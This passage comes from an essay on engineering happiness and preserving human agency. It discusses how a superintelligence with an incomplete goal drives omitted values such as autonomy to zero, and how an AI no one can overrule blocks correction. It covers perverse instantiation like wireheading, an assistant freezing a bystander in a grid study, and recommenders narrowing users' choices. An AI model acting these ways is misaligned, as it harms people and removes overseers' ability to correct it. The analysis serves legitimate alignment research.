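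A narrower range of moods could make mood a worse guide to choice. The formula makes differences in mood 50% larger, but Pearce also imagines a civilisation living between +90 and +100, which would halve the original differences. Suppose two jobs differ by 2 points on the old scale, and a person's estimate of the difference contains a random error with a standard deviation of 2. She then picks the better job 84% of the time. If the error stays the same size, this rises to 93% when her range is +70 to +100, but falls to 69% at +90 to +100 and 52% at +99 to +100. With a fixed error, mood guides choice less and less as the range shrinks and raised gradients approach uniform bliss. If the error shrinks in proportion to the range, she still picks the better job 84% of the time. Which of these would happen depends on how brains represent mood.

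### Leaving autonomy out of the goal

Suppose a superintelligence has 10 units of resources to divide between people's happiness, h, and their autonomy, a. If its only goal is to maximise happiness, it will choose h = 10 and a = 0. It will do this even if it isn't hostile to autonomy, because resources used for autonomy could make people happier instead.

How much this matters depends on what is valuable. Suppose the true value is the square root of h × a, so that neither good is worth much without the other. An even split is worth 5, and the machine's choice is worth 0. If the designers add a rule that a must be at least 2, the machine chooses h = 8 and a = 2, which is worth 4. This crude minimum achieves four fifths of the best possible result, even though the designers have not worked out exactly how much autonomy is worth.

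Adding autonomy to the list of goods may not preserve any of it. Suppose the designers tell the machine to maximise 0.7h + 0.3a. Each unit it moves from autonomy to happiness loses 0.3 and gains 0.7, so it again ends at a = 0. Raising the weight on autonomy to 0.4 gives the same result, and raising it to 0.6 makes the machine reduce happiness to zero instead. If the designers tell it to maximise the product h^0.7 × a^0.3, it settles on h = 7 and a = 3. Besides listing the goods and their weights, an objective list theorist therefore has to say whether a great deal of one good can make up for having none of another.

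A floor under autonomy means that gains in other goods can't make up for losing too much of it. AI Safety Book's *Happiness*, a chapter of an online textbook, suggests something similar. If autonomy belongs on the list of goods that make a life go well, we should rarely conclude that imposing an experience on someone would improve her life. One objection in the chapter is that if autonomy and happiness can both override the other goods, it is unclear whether the list still contains a real variety of goods. This is a problem for the theory, but less of one for an engineer, who could use the floor without a view on what ultimately makes a life go well.

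The model has only two goods, but *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves the result for any number of attributes that people care about. It assumes that more of each attribute is always better, that limited resources force trade-offs, and that the machine's goal leaves out at least one attribute. It also assumes that the machine pushes this goal as far as physically possible and that nobody changes the goal in the meantime. If the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. This is because, if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could advance its goal further by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one that the goal includes.

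This outcome is not always terrible, because the lowest level may be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add stronger conditions: roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and some attribute omitted from the goal must be able to fall very far. People then become worse off without limit, whichever incomplete goal they chose. The autonomy model avoids this result only because its value cannot fall below zero.

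Their example is a content feed scored on four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100, and the feed's true value is the sum of the scores. The best feed scores 5 on each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement ends up with about 7.1 on those two and zero on the others, for a total of about 14. If the feed starts with high diversity and well-being, its true value first rises and then falls as the system optimises. Good early results are therefore poor evidence that an incomplete goal is safe.

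Economists sometimes describe a good outcome in which people have no control. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare scenarios in which AI takes over the world's key decisions. In the best of these, a benevolent AI maximises long-run human utility in a fully automated economy, and people can no longer interfere with it. A definition of utility could include autonomy, but Growiec and Prettner warn that people don't know their own values exactly and pursue imperfect proxies for flourishing, such as GDP or reported life satisfaction. If the AI's goal left out something people value, they would be unable to add it later.

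### Happiness by the wrong route

The model also assumes that h measures what the designers meant by happiness. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom calls it "perverse instantiation" when a machine meets the stated conditions of its goal in a way that defeats its designers' intentions. A machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins, and one told to make them happy might put electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains. Bostrom adds that the machine, like the one whose only goal is paperclips, may understand that nobody meant this and do it anyway.

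Even a hedonist would call the paralysed grin a failure, like the smiling faces in the objection to Hibbard's proposal. But the electrodes might produce more pleasure than any other method, and a strict hedonist would then have to call them a success.

Researchers have tried to help machines recognise bad outcomes by training them on human judgements. The AI Safety Book describes a model that learned from people's ratings to score short written scenarios for well-being. It gives −6 to touching a coin to the exposed prongs of a charger, a dare that Amazon's Alexa once suggested to a ten-year-old girl. Designers could use such scores as an "artificial conscience", which lowers the value a system assigns to any action that scores below a threshold. This should stop a system from suggesting the coin dare, but it would not stop the use of the electrodes if the model gave a blissful patient a high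 score. Ratings of familiar scenes are also a weak guide to situations that no rater has met.

People often need some control over their lives to be happy, so a machine that maximises only happiness might still give them autonomy. It would do so only if real autonomy took fewer resources than any other way of making them feel in control. Suppose the machine has 10 units of resources, and happiness equals the units used for comfort plus four times the square root of the units used for autonomy. The machine will then use 6 for comfort and 4 for autonomy, for a total happiness of 14. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, stress that feeling in control and being in control are different things, and that a system could remove one and leave the other intact. If the machine could produce the same feeling with 1 unit, it would use the other 9 for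 comfort, which would raise happiness to 17 and leave people with no autonomy.

### Correcting the goal along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. In the first, the machine would keep every attribute that its goal omits at that attribute's current level, so that any gain on the stated goal is a real gain. This resembles the floor under autonomy, except that the designers would not have to identify what they had left out. It is hard to build because the machine must avoid disturbing a long and unknown list of things.

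People could also revise the goal at regular intervals. If the machine has reached h = 8 and a = 2, a small increase in autonomy is worth about four times as much as an equal increase in happiness, so they should tell it to work on autonomy until the two are equal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such revisions bring steady improvement, provided that the machine doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react, and doesn't hinder them from changing its goal.

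An intelligence explosion would put the second condition at risk, because a machine might transform society between one review and the next. Under good care, nobody can overrule the machine, so the third condition fails. When the neglected attribute is autonomy, correcting the neglect itself requires autonomy, since people have to notice that they are losing control while they still have enough of it to act. A society might therefore be unable to recover its ability to decide, even though it could later correct a neglect of public health.

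### Rewarding choice itself

Designers could instead make choice the goal. The usual measure is empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. It is the greatest amount of information that someone's actions can carry into the future state of the world. A woman who can reliably bring about any of eight outcomes has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment, because anyone who sees the outcome can tell which of eight things she did. She has 0 bits if all her actions lead to the same outcome, or if a lottery picks one of the eight regardless of what she does.

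The measure reflects only one of Raz's three conditions, the range of options. The widower with five suitable flats has log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. He has the same 2.3 bits when he is too delirious to compare the flats, and when his son has lied to him about four of them, because he could still move into any of the five. The measure also counts trivial and important options equally, so Raz's man in the pit has 3 bits, more than the widower, if he can scratch himself in eight different places.

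Empowerment appeals to engineers because it lets an assistant help someone without guessing what she wants. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied it to programming in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. When a programmer types routine code, her next lines are easy to predict, so her typing carries little information. They trained an assistant to write only as far as a language model finds the code predictable, then stop and leave the next decision to her. Eighteen people compared it with a strong alternative. They preferred it 78% of the time, accepted its suggestions 31% more often, and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted.

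So an assistant can be more useful when it stops at the right point. But the study was small, and too short to show whether people kept more control over their work. The method also relies on the assistant's limits, and a superintelligence that could predict nearly everything a person would do might never have to hand over to them.

Helping one person can disempower another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant that served only the user, on small grids with walls and movable boxes. They counted the bystander as disempowered if its actions influenced what happened less than they would have beside an assistant that acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each set of abilities and trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to work out the user's goal and promote it. The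 table gives the percentage of layouts in which the bystander lost influence.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues suggest an explanation for the 96%. The assistant that inferred the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as interference, and freezing the bystander was an effective way to stop them. The other assistant calculated the user's options on the assumption that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to intervene. An assistant could also harm the bystander by doing nothing. In one layout the bystander began boxed into a corner, and the assistant left it there because the user never needed to go to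 that spot.

When Yang and colleagues rewarded an assistant for empowering both the user and the bystander, the bystander gained in 52% of the layouts where it had previously lost, with no significant change in the rest. The user's success fell significantly. The experiment used a grid of 25 squares and a bystander that never learned to respond, so the percentages don't estimate how often real assistants harm bystanders. But an instruction to empower people is clearly incomplete unless it specifies which people.

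*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) offers a measure of power that covers everyone. For each goal a person might have, Heitzig and Potham calculate the person's chance of attaining it, discounted for delay. They square these chances, add them up, and take the base-2 logarithm of the sum. Someone who can secure either of two outcomes gets 1 + 1 = 2, which is 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two different outcomes, can attain any of the four with a 50% chance. That gives 4 × 0.25 = 1, which is 0 bits.

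They then combine individuals so that the weakest count most. In a simple version, the power of a group is

P = −log₂ (sum over all people of 2^(−I))

where I is a person's power in bits. Two people with 3 bits each give P = 2. If one has 6 bits and the other has none, the average is the same but P is about 0. A machine that maximised P could hardly make up for one person's helplessness by making somebody else mighty.

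Heitzig and Potham expect such a machine to follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes, because each of these leaves people able to attain more of their possible goals. They reason from simplified situations rather than trials. The machine would need a good model of how people behave. In an earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they concluded only that this kind of goal might be safer than having a machine maximise utility directly.

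Heitzig and Potham's formula does not include mood. A machine that maximised it would not impose uniform bliss, since beings that cannot act have no power, but it might leave people free and miserable. In the earlier model, maximising a alone sets h to 0, and this is worth no more than maximising h alone. Heitzig and Potham could reply that people with real power can make themselves happy if they want to. Many could, but the AI Safety Book points out that people often procrastinate, overeat or drink in ways that make them less happy.

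A machine could also keep options open for too long. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small reward for a mere means to a goal can ruin the result. Suppose reaching the real goal earns 100 points, but the machine then needs a thousand periods to start again, so it averages about 0.1 points a period. If the designers also award 5 points for every period spent in the preparatory stage, a machine that maximises its average score will stay there for ever. The paper is about reward in general, but options are often a means of this kind. A machine that earned points for every open option might discourage a woman from marrying anyone, because marrying one man closes off the others.

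### Options that people stop wanting

All these measures count what people could do. *Constructive Alignment* argues that nobody can judge empowerment from the state of the outside world alone, because a system's behaviour also shapes what people believe and prefer. For example, a woman may still be able to reach all eight outcomes after years of advice have left her interested in only one.

Mitelut and colleagues simulated how this might happen with an AI system that is truthful, has no goals of its own and knows exactly what its user values. A simulated person chooses repeatedly among four options that are equally good in the long run. Random influences from the world make each option seem slightly more or less attractive over time. Over 10,000 choices, she keeps choosing all four.

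They then added an AI system that recommends whichever option currently seems best to her and makes it slightly more attractive. Its influence was only one two-hundredth as large as the random influences, but she ended up choosing a single option almost all the time. The random influences largely cancel out, whereas the recommendations keep favouring whichever option is already ahead. When the system knew only her original values, she still lost options, but less severely. A hard limit on how far any option's value could fall preserved her choices better.

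The simulation leaves out boredom, conversation with people who have different tastes, and distrust of the system, any of which might counteract such a small push. The model shows that a tiny bias can accumulate if nothing opposes it, so the important question is how strong the opposing forces are. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) raises a related concern about real assistants, that developers may undermine users' long-term empowerment by optimising for their short-term satisfaction.

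Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to protect people's agency as a separate goal, with a penalty for every worthwhile option that an action takes away. They define agency as having valuable goals available in future and being able to achieve them. A guardian could satisfy this definition by keeping many good options open while making the important decisions itself. In a footnote, they allow that AI systems which choose people's goals for them might be safer than systems which pursue the goals people choose. Such systems would protect agency in their sense but not Raz's condition of independence.

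### Setting a goal when people disagree

Someone has to choose which of these formulas to use. The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold separate two difficulties. The "getting started" problem is how to tell machines what to aim for when people are confused about their own ideals and communities disagree. The "destination" problem is that we might lose our autonomy if we succeed. Price and Vold think safe machines must be morally better than we are, because humans treat strangers and animals badly. Such machines might discourage behaviour we now take for granted, such as favouring our own group, until we lived in "a well-curated moral zoo".

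Price and Vold accept that losing the freedom to behave badly can be progress, as it was when societies banned slavery and child labour, but they worry about who decides. An AI system that allocated a health service's resources might be fairer than the senior doctors who do it now, but it would take away some of the doctors' discretion. They conclude that general intelligence in machines has to come with moral authority. This conclusion seems hasty, because a machine could refuse to help with something wrong, or warn against it, without having the power to stop people from doing it themselves.

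*No Easy Eutopia* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) argues that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, because one serious moral mistake could lose much of it even in a world that seems wonderful. Part of its case treats the value of the future as a product of several factors. With five factors, a civilisation that gets 80% of the way on each achieves only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the possible value. One that gets four perfectly right and 10% of the way on the fifth achieves 10%. If the factors were added with equal weights instead, the same two civilisations would achieve 80% and 82%. The square root of h × a multiplies its factors, while 0.7h + 0.3a adds them, so people who agree on every item in the list may still disagree about whether a future with little autonomy is nearly ideal or nearly worthless.

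One response to disagreement is to divide the resources between views instead of giving them all to one. Suppose hedonists want as much utilitronium as possible, while perfectionists want every person to have a self-governing life and need only a tenth of the resources to provide it. If they gamble for everything at even odds, each side can expect half of what it wants. If they agree to a division, the perfectionists get everything they want and the hedonists get 90%. Pearce's compromise, in which a small civilisation survives inside a vast expanse of hedonium, is a bargain of this kind.

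The bargain works because neither side minds much what the other does with its share, but not all views are like this. Someone who, like Pearce, would walk away from Omelas would object to torture in anyone's share, however much happiness it made possible. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, recommend looking for measures that all sides can accept, such as reducing the risk of extinction in ways that don't increase the risk of vast suffering. Banning extreme suffering in every share might be another, since hedonists could probably avoid such suffering without losing much happiness.

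Dividing shares between views also assigns people to those shares, including people who do not exist yet. A child born into the perfectionists' share would have had no part in the bargain and might prefer bliss. The parties could guarantee everyone a right to move, which would let her leave for uniform bliss, but nobody there could use it to move back.

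## Experiments and case reports: does feeling better weaken decision-making?

Whether a brain with a raised set-point would still make good decisions is an empirical question. If Pearce's claim is right, and agency depends on how mood varies with events and not on its average level, people whose moods are always high but still vary with events should decide as well as anyone else, while people whose moods barely change should decide badly, however cheerful they are. The evidence comes from rats with electrodes in their brains, from patients, and from people with rare mutations, and most of it bears on only one half of the claim.

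### Rats that stimulated their own brains

The image of the blissful, helpless wirehead goes back to an accident in Montreal in the early 1950s, when the psychologist James Olds was learning from Peter Milner how to implant electrodes in rats' brains. Norgren (2015) recounts in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* that Olds aimed for the midbrain but hit the forebrain. He then noticed that the rat kept returning to the part of the table where it had been when he switched on the current. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) presented results from further rats, which could stimulate themselves by pressing a lever.

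HedWeb's *James Olds* reprints Olds's own description of these experiments. The first rat with a lever pressed it about once every five seconds. Another rat, unfed for 24 hours, learned to run halfway down a corridor, where it received electric current, and never went on to the food at the end.

Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, measured how strong the effect was. Rats stepped on a pedal at least 200 times an hour to get current, and up to 7,000 times with the electrode in the most effective place. Without current, rats soon stepped on it no more than about five times an hour. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that gave their feet increasingly painful shocks. Well-fed rats endured far more pain to reach the current than hungry rats did to reach food.

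Olds found that how long such rats keep stimulating themselves depends on where the electrode is, though Pearce told Raal that they keep going until they collapse. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus, deep in the brain, stimulated itself more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Another, with its electrode further forward, seemed to become sated. It responded 1,000 times an hour when it had access for one hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had access for all 24.

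To test whether the rats were seeking the current or were merely caught in a compulsion that a small box encouraged, Olds made them run through a maze to reach the pedal. Their first run averaged over 100 seconds on the first day but 12 seconds on the fourth, before they had received any current that day. They evidently remembered where the current was and headed for it. In the limited sense in which a rat can be an agent, self-stimulation left its ability to learn and pursue a goal intact, but it pursued that one goal at the expense of others.

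The experiment with well-fed rats on the grid gives Pearce some support. Many psychologists of the time believed that animals act only to reduce an unpleasant drive such as hunger or pain. Olds's rats weren't hungry, and they felt no pain until they stepped onto the grid, but they stepped onto it anyway. Apparently, the prospect of something attractive can motivate animals that aren't already suffering, as it would have to in a world without suffering.

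### Wanting without liking

Olds measured how hard rats would work for the current, which doesn't show that they enjoyed it. Psychologists then took reward to mean pleasure, but reward can occur without pleasure. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson of the University of Michigan distinguish "wanting", being drawn to a reward, from "liking", the pleasure of receiving it. They judge a rat's liking from its face. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do.

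*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes experiments that destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in two reward-related regions of rats' brains. The rats no longer voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward. But when experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths, they licked their lips as much as normal rats do. They could also learn to dislike the solution, and gaped at it after taste-aversion training. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats work harder for food without showing more pleasure in eating it.

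Studies of people fit this pattern. Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine, and patients can become apathetic about milkshakes while still rating the taste as highly as anyone else. Some patients on medication for the disease develop behaviour that resembles addiction. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of the drug or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and insisted they were pressing them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

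Pearce's claim needs amending because variation in pleasure is not enough to produce action. The rats without dopamine still responded differently to sweet and bitter tastes, but they did nothing to get one or avoid the other. A being whose moods ranged from +70 to +100 might lie still and enjoy whatever happened to it if its wanting system were weak. The cocaine users show that people can also act on a difference they don't feel. Pearce's scale describes only mood, but an engineer who wanted happy agents would have to maintain wanting as well.

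A rat pressing a lever for stimulation may therefore be driven more than pleased, which fits how it behaves after the current goes off. Olds's first lever-pressing rat tried about seven more times and fell asleep, but a single free shock started it again. *Dopamine and Beyond*, a 2022 review, calls this the priming effect, in which a rat pursues stimulation most energetically just after receiving some. Similarly, someone who has just eaten one salted peanut often wants a second, whether or not the first was especially nice, whereas someone who has just enjoyed a good meal does not usually want another. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, suggest that the classic "pleasure electrodes" may not have produced pleasure.

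If Robinson and Berridge are right, wireheading is a poor example of happiness. Critics can't use the rats to show that great happiness destroys the ability to choose, because the rats may not have been very happy. Pearce can't infer from their steady pressing that pleasure never wears off, because the pressing shows only that they kept wanting the current. He also expects boosting dopamine to make more activities rewarding, but on Robinson and Berridge's account, it might make people pursue more things without enjoying them more.

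Their account has limits. Lip-licking is a sign of pleasure in a taste, which is very different from a person's general mood, and rats can't report how they feel. Some prominent addiction researchers still describe dopamine as a source of pleasure. Robinson and Berridge also stress that people vary. Only 25–40% of those who try heroin become addicted, so even a powerful drug doesn't take over everyone's choices.

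The difference between wanting and liking also affects how hard Pearce's project would be. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the brain's wanting system is large and robust, whereas liking depends on a few small "hedonic hotspots" and is easily disrupted. That may be why people have intense desires more often than intense pleasures. A crude intervention would be more likely to increase wanting than happiness.

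### Electrodes in people

Unlike rats, people with electrodes in their brains can report what they feel. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that deliver a weak current to a chosen region, and doctors adjust the settings afterwards. Doctors use this treatment for Parkinson's disease and, more experimentally, for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and depression.

*Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* draws on interviews with 18 patients. Seven had gone through hypomanic phases, periods of unusually high mood and energy that lasted about two days and usually began after doctors increased the voltage. Most of the seven enjoyed these phases and wished they had lasted longer, but two found their high spirits a bit too much. Nine of the 18 patients also reported memory problems, and six had trouble finding words. Stimulation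 could therefore impair decisions for reasons unrelated to mood.

Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* discusses a German patient whose case appeared in a 2012 medical article, "How Happy Is Too Happy?" He had obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety, and was treated with electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. His doctors raised the voltage step by step while he rated how he felt. At the top setting the happiness overwhelmed him and his anxiety rose, so they chose a lower one that controlled his symptoms. The next day he asked them to turn it up a little so that he would feel happier over the following weeks, but they refused.

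He does not seem to have lost his judgement. He had tried the settings, knew that the highest was unpleasant, and asked for something in between. When the doctors refused, he accepted their decision. But nobody tested his decisions at each voltage, and an afternoon of adjustments can't show how he would have managed his money or his marriage after a year at the setting he wanted. The 2012 article found no convincing objection in principle to using stimulation to make people happier than normal, but opposed it for now because the benefits were unproven, the possible harm was severe and the costs were high.

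His case also raises the question of independence. He had the capacity to decide and several settings to choose from, but someone else controlled the device. A patient whose mood depends on a device that only his doctor can adjust is like the servant with the kind master, even if the doctor has excellent reasons for every refusal.

Letting patients control their own brain stimulation can also cause harm. *Compulsive Thalamic Self-Stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a woman who had an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain and could adjust the current herself. At times she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and hygiene, and she developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She begged her relatives to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back. She knew what she was doing and wished she could stop, but she was unable to act on her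 judgement.

Researchers disagree about how often stimulation changes people more deeply. *Losing Meaning* mentions patients who felt alienated or more impulsive, or said they felt like a robot, but adds that it is unclear how common such changes are and whether the stimulation causes them. These patients also had serious illnesses before surgery. A man whose compulsions took up eight hours a day may be much freer afterwards, however the stimulation affects his mood.

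### Good moods in the laboratory

For decades, psychologists have put healthy volunteers in a good mood, typically with a funny film, a small present or a happy memory, and then tested how they think. In a review, Mitchell and Phillips (2007) found that mild good moods tend to help people generate ideas but can hurt performance on some tests of planning and working memory. Baas, De Dreu and Nijstad (2008), in *A Meta-Analysis of 25 Years of Mood-Creativity Research*, found that people in good moods were more creative than people in neutral ones. The effect was small, with a correlation of 0.15, which means mood accounted for about 2% of the differences between people's scores. Lively moods such as happiness helped, but calm ones such as relaxation did not.

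Good moods can also make people careless. In *Happiness and Stereotypic Thinking in Social Judgment* (Bodenhausen, Kramer and Süsser, 1994), students judged whether someone was guilty of misconduct. Those in a good mood relied more on stereotypes about the accused. The difference disappeared when they expected to justify their verdicts, so happy students could evidently still think carefully when they had a reason to.

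These results seem to count against Pearce, since feeling better made some judgements worse. But the volunteers' moods had just gone up, and the effect lasted for minutes. According to a well-known theory by the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore, people treat their mood as information about their situation, so when they feel good they assume all is well and look less closely. Someone who felt good all the time might learn that the feeling tells her nothing about her situation, or she might always be a little careless. Pearce needs the first to be true. A ten-minute experiment can't show which would happen, because it improves people's moods by changing them, and so can't separate the effect of a good mood from the effect of the change.

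### Hyperthymia and mania

People whose moods have been high for years would be better evidence. Pearce points to hyperthymic people, who are cheerful, energetic and confident for most of their lives and often need little sleep. In mania, by contrast, judgement clearly fails. A manic episode lasts at least a week, unless the person needs hospital treatment sooner. People in one may hardly sleep, believe they have extraordinary powers, spend their savings or start several businesses at once, and they take little notice of warnings from friends.

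Hyperthymic and manic people both feel good, but events still affect the moods of hyperthymic people, whereas a manic person may stay elated while his life falls apart. This contrast appears to support Pearce's argument, but mania changes much more than mood. It speeds up thought, raises energy and self-confidence, and greatly strengthens the pursuit of rewards, any of which could explain the bad decisions. Mania isn't always pleasant either. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* describes a patient who became hypomanic and markedly irritable on one setting. Both problems went away when his doctors changed how the electrodes delivered the current.

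The bigger weakness is how psychiatrists sort people into the two groups. A cheerful, energetic woman who runs a successful company counts as hyperthymic. If she bankrupts the company during a month of enthusiasm and little sleep, she is likely to be diagnosed with bipolar disorder. Because the hyperthymic group leaves out people whose high mood has seriously damaged their lives, its good record is weak evidence about how risky high mood is. Some psychiatrists also regard hyperthymia as a mild condition related to bipolar disorder. Hyperthymic people do show that a lastingly high mood is compatible with a competent life.

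### Lives with little pain or fear

Pearce wants to replace pain with a gentler signal. Some people are born without pain or any substitute for it. *An SCN9A Channelopathy Causes Congenital Inability to Experience Pain* (Cox and colleagues, 2006) describes six such children from three related families in northern Pakistan. Mutations had disabled their SCN9A gene, which nerve cells need to send pain signals. The children had normal intelligence, but all had bitten their lips or tongues badly when they were small, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had suffered broken bones or bone infections. The researchers first heard of the condition through a boy who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals as a street performer. He died at about fourteen after jumping off a roof.

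Nobody reported that these children were unusually happy, so their cases are not evidence about living at a high level of mood. They illustrate the other half of Pearce's claim, because injury did not make the children feel worse and they protected their bodies badly. A superintelligence that removed pain would expose everyone to the same dangers unless it also provided another warning or made bodies much harder to injure.

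A woman in Scotland comes closer to the life that Pearce imagines. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) reports that at 66 she had a hand operation that patients normally find very painful. She took only paracetamol afterwards and rated her pain at 0 out of 10. A year earlier she had needed a hip replacement, although the badly worn joint had never hurt. She had broken her wrist without needing painkillers, and she often realised she was burning herself only when she smelled it. Very hot chilli peppers gave her a "pleasant glow".

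Her doctors describe her as talkative, happy and optimistic. She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. She also reported long-standing memory lapses, such as losing words mid-sentence and mislaying her keys.

Habib and colleagues traced her condition to a common genetic variant that makes the enzyme FAAH less active and a small deletion in a neighbouring stretch of DNA that they named FAAH-OUT. FAAH breaks down anandamide, a molecule that acts on the same receptors as cannabis and influences pain, fear and mood. The woman's blood contained about 70% more anandamide than that of four people used for comparison, and roughly three times as much of two related molecules. Her son, who has the deletion but not the common variant, is only partly insensitive to pain. Her mother and daughter don't have the deletion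 and feel pain normally.

Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, worked out how the deletion reduces the activity of the FAAH gene. Making the same cut in one copy of the DNA in human kidney cells lowered the gene's activity by about half. The deleted stretch contains a switch that normally boosts the gene, and without it the cell also attaches more of the chemical tags that shut the gene down. They also compared the woman's skin cells with those of four other women and found that 797 genes were at least twice as active in hers and 348 were less than half as active. One of the more active genes makes BDNF, a protein with antidepressant effects, which might help to explain her good mood.

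Skin cells may not show what happens in the brain, and any two women's skin cells will differ for many reasons, so some of the 1,145 differences may have nothing to do with the deletion. But the result makes it unlikely that an engineer could edit this stretch of DNA and change only pain. Drug companies have also found this system hard to control. Over the past twenty years they have developed many drugs that block FAAH, but none has reached the market. One raised the relevant molecules in people with arthritis of the knee but didn't relieve their pain, and another killed a volunteer in a trial, apparently because it also acted on other targets.

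Her life is good evidence that someone with hardly any pain or anxiety can still run her own affairs. She reached her late sixties fit and active, married twice, brought up two children, and gave written consent to the research. She fared better than the SCN9A children, perhaps because she still feels something when she is hurt. But no one has published a test of her decision-making, and her memory lapses are a reason for caution, particularly since blocking FAAH also impairs short-term memory in rodents.

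Her scores also don't prove that her set-point is high. The questionnaires measure how often someone has recently felt anxious or low, so the best possible score is zero, and many ordinary people score zero in a good fortnight. The questionnaires can't distinguish +2 from +8. Her doctors also met her because of her operations. Habib and colleagues think there are probably others like her, but any who died young in accidents would not have been seen at a pain clinic at 66, as she was.

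### What would count against Pearce

The woman in Scotland shows that a person can manage her own life without anxiety. Her case doesn't show how most people would fare with her mutations, since another carrier might be reckless or forgetful enough to need constant help. Researchers can control causes much better in animal experiments, but rats don't plan careers or keep promises, and researchers can judge how a rat feels only from its behaviour.

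A direct test would measure the level of mood and its responsiveness separately. Researchers could recruit several hundred adults, including as many cheerful ones as possible, and ask them five times a day for a month how they feel. The answers would show each person's average mood and how much their mood changes after good and bad events. Everyone would then play a card game in which one deck pays better than the other, until the payoffs switch without warning. Good players notice their losses and change decks quickly.

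If Pearce is right, how quickly people switch decks depends on how responsive their mood is, not on their average mood. It would count against his claim if, among people with equally responsive moods, the happier ones kept losing for longer. The problem would be more serious if responsiveness always fell as average mood rose, so that nobody was both very happy and normally sensitive to bad news. In that case, the two could not be separated in human brains as they are, and raised gradients would require a new kind of brain. To avoid the selection problem with hyperthymia, researchers should recruit people by mood alone, including those diagnosed with bipolar disorder.

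Even a result in his favour would cover only the existing human range. Evidence that people at +8 decide as well as people at +2 gives some reason to expect the same at +12, but very little reason to expect it at +70, where there are no brains to study.

### How far genes could move the set-point

Twin studies suggest that set-points are partly genetic. Identical twins share nearly all their DNA and fraternal twins share about half of what varies between people, so if identical twins are more alike in well-being, genes probably explain some of the difference. Bartels (2015), in *Genetics of Wellbeing and Its Components*, combined such studies and estimated the heritability of well-being at 36%. Genetic differences therefore account for about a third of the variation in well-being between the people studied. This doesn't mean that a third of any one person's happiness comes from her genes,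 and it doesn't limit how much a new mutation could affect well-being.

Very many genetic variants are involved in well-being. Okbay and colleagues (2016) examined the DNA of almost 300,000 people and found only three variants reliably linked to it. Each copy of one of these variants was associated with a change in well-being of less than 0.02 standard deviations. Baselmans and colleagues (2019), in *Multivariate Genome-Wide Analyses of the Well-Being Spectrum*, added data on related traits such as depressive symptoms and found 304 associations.

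Parents who use IVF could in principle choose the embryo with the most promising variants, but the expected gain is tiny. A score based on the 2016 results explained roughly 1% of the differences in well-being. Siblings vary about half as much as strangers in such a score, so it would explain about 0.5% of the variance between embryos from the same parents. The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the middle of the group. The expected gain is then

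1.54 × √0.005 ≈ 0.11 standard deviations

which would move an average child from the 50th percentile of well-being to about the 54th. A perfect score, which captured the whole 36%, would give 0.65 standard deviations and reach about the 74th percentile. Neither would take the child outside the range of happiness that people already experience.

Gene editing could go further, since it isn't limited to the variants that two parents carry. If each helpful variant adds about 0.017 standard deviations and the effects add up, raising well-being by one standard deviation would take about sixty edits, far more than anyone has attempted in a human embryo. This estimate holds only if the variants themselves cause the effect and are not just inherited alongside whatever does. Copying a rare mutation with a large effect, such as the FAAH-OUT deletion, would take far fewer edits, but it would also reproduce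 the mutation's other effects.

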